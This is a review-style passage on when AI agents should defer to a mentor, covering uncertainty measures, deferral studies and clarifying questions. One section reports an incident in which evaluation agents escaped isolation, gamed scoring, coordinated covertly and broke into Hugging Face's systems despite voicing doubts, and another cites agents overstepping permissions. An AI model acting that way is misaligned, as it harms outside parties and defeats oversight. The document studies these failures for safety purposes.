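Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repetition to split models' errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a variable part, called variance:

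error = bias² + variance.

On a test where a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, an agent that fails with probability f has an average squared distance of f from a perfect score. The bias is the distance of its average score from 1, which is also f. Bias² is therefore f² and the variance is f(1 − f), which add up to f.

Suppose that two agents each attempt two tests many times and fail half of the time overall:

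| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails one test, never the other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each test half of the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

The first agent's attempts all agree, including on the test it always fails. The second agent's attempts conflict on both tests, which is a warning that it may be wrong. Variance measures how much the attempts differ, so a developer can calculate it without knowing the right result. Bias measures how far the attempts are from the right result, which is unknown while the agent is working. A trigger based on disagreement can therefore detect variable errors but not systematic ones.

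For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues calculate variance with the same formula as spread, but they apply it to repeated answers from one model instead of predictions from several models. One model's systematic error can therefore still show up as disagreement with a second model that doesn't make it.

Hägele and colleagues measured the two parts on exam questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts each. They used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, none of which is a leading model now. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was true even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. The result is encouraging for using disagreement between attempts as a signal to defer,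 because agents most need such a signal on long tasks.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions, but their remaining errors on the easy questions were more systematic. On the hardest questions, errors were as variable as in smaller models or more so, though that trend was noisy. If the same is true of agents' work, repeated attempts won't reveal a larger model's remaining errors on routine requests. A novelty trigger wouldn't flag those requests either, so both signals would miss the same errors. But "easy" here means exam questions that took one model little reasoning, and nobody has repeated the test on agents' everyday tasks.

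Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance but not the bias, or systematic error. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers averaged, so averaging ten answers removes about 90 per cent of it.

An agent usually can't do this with real actions, because it can't undo the effects of each attempt. It could write its next command ten times and compare the results before running any of them. That would show whether its choice varies between two commands, but not how differently the run might go afterwards.

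Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training objectives matched those tasks well. Their conclusion excludes the important case where training rewards the wrong thing. In that case, they worry that systematic error will come to dominate as models improve, because better models pursue the rewarded thing more reliably. This concern applies to agents that pursue a measurable stand-in for the intended goal.

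We can't tell from Zhang and colleagues' results which kind of error overstepping is, because each set-up attempted each task only once.

### What the July 2026 incident shows about doubt

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published an account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, published another, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to the outside researchers, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined the attack.

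The main cause seems to have been that the agents pursued a passing score as a stand-in for the goal. Most of them aimed to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could pass without solving the task as instructed. Many of their tasks were impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 included 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board.

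Whether the situation was unfamiliar depends on what it is compared with. Agents that found the board often expressed great excitement, and their instructions didn't mention other agents, so a detector that used the assigned task as its reference might well have flagged the situation. But OpenAI also found that agents had been leaving each other messages in this way during training since May, and that this became more common over one of the training runs that produced the main model involved. A detector fitted to that training might have classed the board as normal. Neither account gives a novelty score for any run, so this remains a guess.

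More is known about what the agents wrote in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs of awareness and found strong evidence that agents often recognized that they or others were doing something unintended. They found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. The August accounts don't support Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the agents may not have considered their work cheating.

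The doubts rarely changed what the agents did. OpenAI quotes one agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but carried on to get a solution. Another recognized that it shouldn't run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but continued when a different agent posted a go-ahead it had no authority to give. A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

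AI agents did most of this analysis, and Wijk and colleagues expect that it contains mistakes they didn't catch. The accounts establish only that agents expressed doubt in words. Nobody has compared how often agents voiced such doubts before harmful actions and before harmless ones, so the number of false alarms that a trigger based on them would cause is unknown.

Still, in at least some of these runs, a usable warning appeared in writing, and the agent could overrule it. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is made in hindsight, but such a monitor would at least have let someone other than the agent make the decision.

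### Measuring novelty against a narrower range

One reply to the argument is to choose a narrower reference distribution. If developers had approved an agent only for solving one task on one isolated computer, any contact with another company's servers would count as novel, whatever the model had seen in training. With a narrower range, more of an agent's errors count as errors on unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example of an approved range, the trigger prevented 15 of 29 failures, a much larger share than 6 of 55, but it also caused 300 interruptions.

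But when the range is that narrow, ordinary access controls can enforce most of it without uncertainty estimates. A novelty trigger would be a backup for cases like July's, in which agents get past the controls.

It also can't replace permission, because an action can be common without the user having allowed it. Deleting emails is normal for a mail assistant, and thousands of users may have asked for it, but their requests don't authorize the agent to delete the messages of a user who only asked for suggestions.

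### Doubt about what the user wants or permits

The other reply is to directly estimate the uncertainty that comes from incomplete requests. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, that researchers have neglected this kind of uncertainty. A user may leave the task unclear or omit facts that the answer depends on. In their example, a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country.

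If t stands for a task the user might have in mind, x for the conversation so far and y for what the agent does next, then

P(y | x) = Σₜ P(y | t) P(t | x).

Suppose that someone at the bicycle shop writes "clean up the customer table". The agent estimates a 60 per cent chance that this means merging duplicates and a 40 per cent chance that it means deleting inactive customers. Both are very familiar database tasks that it can do reliably, so all of its uncertainty, 0.97 bits, is about which one the person wants.

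Asking the user can remove this kind of uncertainty, but more training can't, because only the user has the missing information. The uncertainty therefore counts as epistemic here, although Kirchhof and colleagues say that the label depends on whether the agent can ask. The user is a suitable mentor for such questions, even if they know much less about databases than the agent does.

Oh and colleagues point out that most methods measure only the uncertainty of the answer once the request is given, and leave out uncertainty about the request itself. Their formula for an agent's total uncertainty gives the user's initial request its own term. Models have also been poor at noticing ambiguity. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study in which the best model, the now very old GPT-3.5 Turbo, detected ambiguous questions with 57 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Human judges found only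 53 per cent of the follow-up questions helpful.

For permission, an agent should defer when its estimated chance that an action is allowed is below some threshold, rather than when its uncertainty is high. If it puts that chance at 50 per cent, its uncertainty is 1 bit. At 1 per cent, its uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, because it is nearly certain that the action is not allowed. A trigger that fires on high uncertainty would stop the agent in the first case and let it go ahead in the second. Many of the July agents seem to have been in the second case, since they weren't unsure whether the attack was allowed.

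Such a rule still depends on an accurate estimate. An agent that never considers whether it needs permission to delete an email will rate the chance near 100 per cent and proceed. More reasoning may not help. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents overstepped in 19.3 per cent of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort.

Training might do more. OpenAI says it is expanding training in which graders reward a model for recognizing broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely, but it reports no results from this training in its account of the incident.

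Some evidence links asking the user to better behaviour. Agents overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing the task, compared with 21.6 per cent of runs in which they didn't. Together with the overall rate, these figures imply that agents asked in only about a third of runs. The comparison doesn't prove that asking reduced overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask and may have done so on tasks where the limits were easier to see.

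## When the signal fires, does deferring help?

Deferring helps when the mentor would do better than the agent and the interruption itself does little damage. In tests where a larger model takes over uncertain steps, agents complete more tasks, although much of the gain comes from using the larger model at all, regardless of which steps it takes over. Warning an agent that it is about to fail and then leaving it to continue alone often makes it do worse. Nearly all of this evidence is about models getting help from other models rather than from people.

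### Most alarms are false when mistakes are rare

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and makes a mistake on 1 per cent of them, which means 2 mistakes and 198 correct steps on average. A detector that catches 80 per cent of mistakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct steps will flag an average of 1.6 mistakes and 9.9 correct steps, so only about one flag in seven will mark a real mistake.

This would be an excellent detector. If the scores of mistakes and of correct steps follow normal distributions with the same variance, its AUROC is 0.96, far above what early monitors achieve within a task. The false alarms arise because correct steps outnumber mistakes 99 to 1. If the agent made mistakes on 36 per cent of its steps, 90 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct.

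How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on the costs. As before, with a mentor who puts every mistake right, the agent should defer when the chance of a mistake exceeds c/H, the harm of asking divided by the harm of a mistake. For this detector and a 200-step run, that gives:

| Harm of a mistake, in interruptions | Defer when the chance of a mistake exceeds | Mistakes caught, out of 2 | Needless interruptions, out of 198 |
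|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.2 | 3 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.97 | 75 |

The last row is correct if the mentor corrects every mistake, but a mentor who gets 77 questions in one run may start approving them without reading.

An operator can avoid this by using a low threshold only for actions that nobody can undo. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated almost a million actions by agents, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 200-step run contains 1.6 irreversible actions on average, so the agent could ask about each one and still interrupt less often than in the first row. Recognizing these actions is difficult, though, and Claude's ratings may have missed some, like `make migrate`.

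### Does the mentor know more?

The threshold c/H assumes a mentor who never fails. Learning to defer drops this assumption. Let e(x) be the agent's chance of a mistake in situation x and m(x) the mentor's chance, and let r(x) be 1 if the agent defers and 0 if it acts. The aim is to minimize the average of

(1 − r(x)) · H · e(x) + r(x) · (H · m(x) + c).

The first term is the expected harm when the agent acts, and the second is the expected harm when it defers. Developers can train the agent and the rule together, so that the agent concentrates on cases where the mentor is weak. For a fixed agent, the best rule compares the two terms in each situation and defers when

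e(x) − m(x) > c/H.

The agent's uncertainty affects only e(x). Suppose c/H is 5 per cent and the bicycle shop's agent faces these decisions:

| Decision | Mentor | Agent's chance of a mistake | Mentor's chance | Defer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two couriers will be late tomorrow | Shop owner | 45% | 45% | No |
| Whether "clean up the customer table" means merging or deleting | Whoever wrote it | 40% | 1% | Yes |
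| What "sync" does to a table | Database engineer | 30% | 2% | Yes |
| What "sync" does to a table | Shop assistant | 30% | 50% | No |

An agent that defers wherever its uncertainty is highest would ask about the couriers first, but the owner can only guess about them too. The last two rows have the same agent and the same uncertainty, but only one of the mentors is worth asking.

To apply the rule, a developer needs to know how often the mentor is wrong in each kind of situation. That takes records of the mentor's decisions on similar cases, and these records are expensive to collect when the mentor is a person. If the mentor is another model, its average accuracy may be misleading, because strong models often make the same mistakes as the agent.

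Deferring only on epistemic uncertainty would at least avoid deferring questions like the one about the couriers. Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, did this for question answering. They estimated each prediction's excess decision risk, the extra loss from deciding by the model's confidence instead of the true probability. They then passed predictions with high excess risk to stronger models.

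Excess risk can be high even when a model is calibrated. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident in each of 100 answers, of which 50 come from a group where it is right 90 per cent of the time and 50 from a group where it is right half the time. It is right 70 per cent of the time overall, so it is calibrated, but an operator who accepts any answer with confidence above 60 per cent would wrongly accept the second group. Melo and colleagues report that finding such groups made their system more accurate and cheaper than competing ones. They also found that these hidden differences shrink as models get larger.

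### Passing uncertain steps to a larger model

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested deference in agents that act over many steps. At each step, a smaller model reasons and then picks a command in a separate call. The uncertainty score that worked best was the average of −log p over the command's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. If the score exceeds a threshold, a larger model reasons from scratch and its command replaces the smaller model's. The smaller model takes over again at the next step.

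They tested this on 400 household tasks in ALFWorld and on 200 runs of MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. These are the success rates with Qwen3-80B as the smaller model and GPT-5.2 as the larger one:

| | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Deferring at random steps | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Deferring at uncertain steps | 80.8% | 95.0% |
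| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, deferring to GPT-5.2 at uncertain steps took 1,447 calls, about 15 per cent of the 9,898 used when GPT-5.2 worked alone. On MiniGrid, the share was 18 per cent.

Deferring clearly helped, but most of the gain didn't depend on the uncertainty score. On ALFWorld, deferring at random steps with about as many calls added 8.7 points, and deferring at uncertain steps instead added another 3.8. That 3.8-point gain is only slightly larger than the statistical error. On MiniGrid, using the score added 2 points with about a fifth fewer calls. Deferring at uncertain steps beat random deferral for every pair of models, so the advantage is probably real.

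Random deferral did well because the smaller model made many mistakes. GPT-5.2 judged 856 of Qwen3-80B's 2,411 steps (36 per cent) to be unhelpful, so a random deferral had more than a one-in-three chance of falling on a bad step. If only one step in a hundred were a mistake, random deferral would be nearly useless and the score would matter far more. The score would also have to be better than the one used here, which had an AUROC of 0.68 for telling helpful steps from unhelpful ones.

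Piatrashyn and colleagues' trigger for deferring uses only the smaller model's uncertainty and doesn't estimate whether the larger model would do better, although they cite Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 work on learning to defer. This is reasonable when the larger model is better at most steps. It might work badly with a helper that is better than the smaller model at some things and worse at others.

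On ALFWorld, most deferrals came late in the run, because the smaller model became more uncertain as it got deeper into a bad attempt. That would often be too late to prevent an irreversible mistake.

### Interruptions can derail good runs

Acting on a trigger can also lower an agent's success rate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict from a partial run whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.94, though this figure pools different tasks and may partly reflect differences in their difficulty. When the critic predicted failure, the agent continued without a mentor taking over. The system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

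To see when this helps, let p be the share of tasks the agent fails on its own. Interventions turn a share r of those failures into successes (recovery) and a share d of the successes into failures (disruption). The change in the success rate is therefore

p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only when

p > d/(r + d).

In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent failed about 89 per cent of the time, with a recovery rate of about 12 per cent and a disruption rate of about 56 per cent. The formula gives a break-even failure rate of 82 per cent and predicts a gain of about 4.5 points, close to the 4.7 that Vasudev and colleagues measured. At the same recovery and disruption rates, an agent that failed only 20 per cent of the time would lose 42 points. These rates are rough because the agent succeeded on only about one task in ten, which leaves few successes from which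 to estimate disruption.

On HotpotQA, where the agents usually succeed, no version of the intervention raised the success rate. The third column gives the best result among the four versions tested, and the last column shows what would happen if the system intervened only in runs that were going to fail.

| Agent | No intervention | Best intervention | With perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
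| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% |

Even perfect prediction gains only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would gain 7 to 11.

This low ceiling is weak evidence about handing over to a mentor. With perfect prediction, d is zero and the gain is p · r, so the table implies recovery rates of only 11 to 18 per cent. These rates are low because the failing agent had to rescue itself. If a mentor took over and rescued 60 per cent of Qwen's failing runs, perfect prediction would gain 26 points. A mentor might also cause less disruption, because it can approve a correct action and let the run continue, whereas undoing an action always rejects it.

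Nearly all the disruption on HotpotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent was about to give a correct answer. Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening that early. Waiting does little harm in question answering, but an agent asked to run `make migrate` may do so on its first step, before any intervention.

### Where in a run should someone step in?

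*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of help at every point in a run. The researchers recorded 1,864 runs by two open models with roughly 30 billion parameters, using AppWorld (a set of everyday apps), ALFWorld and a simulated shop. They then replayed each run up to every step before the last, gave the agent one of four kinds of help, and let it finish. The four kinds were a prompt to reflect, a critic's feedback, a next action chosen by a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

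On AppWorld, the uncertainty scores distinguished failing runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but they were of little use for deciding when to help. Within a failed run, the best score's ranking of steps had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the ranking by actual gain from help. The scores that best detected failure were not the best at identifying the right step for help.

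Finding the agent's mistake didn't identify the best time to help. In runs that help could rescue, a judge model usually placed the first error in the last third of the run, while help was most useful in the middle. Helping at a step judged wrong also gained less than helping at one judged right, possibly because help comes too late once the agent has acted on its mistake. For irreversible actions, the best time to help must be before the action, when there is no mistake to find yet.

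Help also made some runs worse. On AppWorld, where scores range from 0 to 1, helping at a random step of a successful run lowered its score by up to 0.14 on average for one model and 0.32 for the other.

Li, Duan and colleagues then trained a monitor called VoS to predict the gain from helping at each step, using 14 uncertainty scores and the measured outcomes. VoS steps in only if the predicted gain is above a threshold, which they set to limit how many successful runs it disturbs. It raised performance in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. In half of those settings, the monitor could read the finished run and then roll it back, which isn't possible after an irreversible action. In the other six, it had to decide during the run, and the average gain was 6.9 points. On AppWorld, where success rates were between 65 and 70 per cent, the gains when it decided during the run were 4.6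 points for one model and 1.1 for the other.

These results suggest that uncertainty scores are more useful for helping predict the mentor's effect than for triggering deferral on their own. But the data needed to train such a predictor are hard to get outside a simulation. A developer can replay a simulated household task from every step, but can't do the same with a migration on a live customer database, let alone thousands of times with a person giving the help.

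### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods use past cases to set a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Suppose a developer has the uncertainty scores from 99 past steps on which the agent made a mistake, and the agent defers whenever a new score is at least as high as the fifth lowest of those. If the next mistake is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The agent misses the mistake only if the score takes one of the lowest five places, which has a 5 per cent chance of happening.

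This works for any score and any model, but it doesn't limit false alarms. An uninformative score would still meet the limit on misses, but the agent would defer on about 95 per cent of all steps. Strict limits also require a lot of data, since limiting misses to 0.1 per cent takes at least 999 past mistakes. VoS uses a similar calculation on successful runs, so its threshold limits false alarms instead of misses. Li, Duan and colleagues describe that limit as calibrated but not guaranteed, because they retrain the monitor after setting it.

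The guarantee holds only if past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities. Lin and colleagues point out that the usual assumption of independent cases from one distribution generally fails for agents, because an agent's actions and deferrals both affect its later inputs. Suppose an agent that never defers makes 100 mistakes, 5 of which score below the threshold and would be missed. Once the agent defers, the mentor's early help prevents 75 of the 95 high-scoring mistakes. The 5 low-scoring ones remain, so the agent now misses 5 of 25, or 20 per cent, up from 5 per cent. The number of misses can also rise, for example if a false note that the customer table is intact makes the agent confident in every later step.

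*ReDAct* shows a mild version of this effect. Piatrashyn and colleagues used runs without deferral to choose a threshold at which the larger model would step in five times per run. In the tests, it stepped in about 3.6 times on ALFWorld and 3.5 on MiniGrid. They attribute such gaps to the larger model's actions, which change the scores at later steps, and suggest adjusting the threshold during a trial period with deferral on.

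A developer can still get a weaker guarantee, which limits the share of successful runs that the agent interrupts at least once. Until the first deferral, a run is the same as it would have been without a trigger, so the developer can set the threshold using the highest uncertainty score from each past successful run. The guarantee requires new tasks to resemble the old ones, but the steps within a run can depend on each other.

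### Asking a person

No agent in these experiments deferred to a person. *ReDAct* and Melo and colleagues' system pass decisions to stronger models, Vasudev and colleagues' agents get only a retry or a warning, and Li, Duan and colleagues' agents get help from models. Piatrashyn and colleagues mention one method that does involve people, *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023), which uses conformal prediction to decide when to hand a step to a human. That method has to score every possible action, which is impractical when there are many.

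Research on clarifying questions comes closer, because the user has the missing information. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) removed details from software problems in SWE-bench Verified and tested a system that separates detecting missing information from writing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system solved 69.4 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.2 per cent for a standard single agent. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reports improvements of up to 74 per cent when models can ask questions about incomplete tasks, but finds that they struggle to tell which tasks are incomplete.

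These gains are probably larger than a real mentor would provide. The tasks come from past problems in public projects, so whoever answers questions stands in for the person who wrote the request. Removing details from the requests also guarantees there is something useful to ask. A real user may be away or not have decided what they want.

Agents also fail to ask questions they need to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that Edwards and Schuster's method often misses such questions. *CONTRA* generates many candidate questions, then keeps those whose answers would change how the code behaves. This is close to the learning-to-defer rule, since a question is worth asking only if the answer could change the action. With up to five questions per task, *CONTRA* had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones for all four agents tested, including one built on GPT-5.5.

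*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that signs of greater potential damage had only a weak effect on what agents did. It tested agents on 69 groups of tasks in running and maintaining software, varying how clearly the instructions stated the goal and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. In terms of the cost table, the agents hardly moved their threshold as H grew, so a developer can't rely on them to ask more readily when more is at stake unless they are told to.

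The best evidence on how agents and people interact in ordinary work comes from Anthropic's analysis of about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13 per cent) or get approval before an action (11 per cent).

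Anthropic takes the fact that Claude asks more questions on complex tasks as a sign that it has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude, the model being studied, also classified the data. The pattern would look much the same if Claude asked more simply because complex tasks involve more choices.

By default, Claude Code users must approve each action. In the same data, new users switch to automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users haven't stopped paying attention, because they interrupt in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. But an interruption comes after the agent has started to act, so it has the same weakness as a late warning.

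Anthropic's study doesn't compare how sessions went when Claude asked a question with how those sessions would have gone if it hadn't. To make that comparison, researchers could let an agent work on a disposable copy of a real project. Each time the agent tried to ask a question, they would randomly either pass it to the user or tell the agent to use its own judgement. The difference in outcomes would show how much the user's answers helped.
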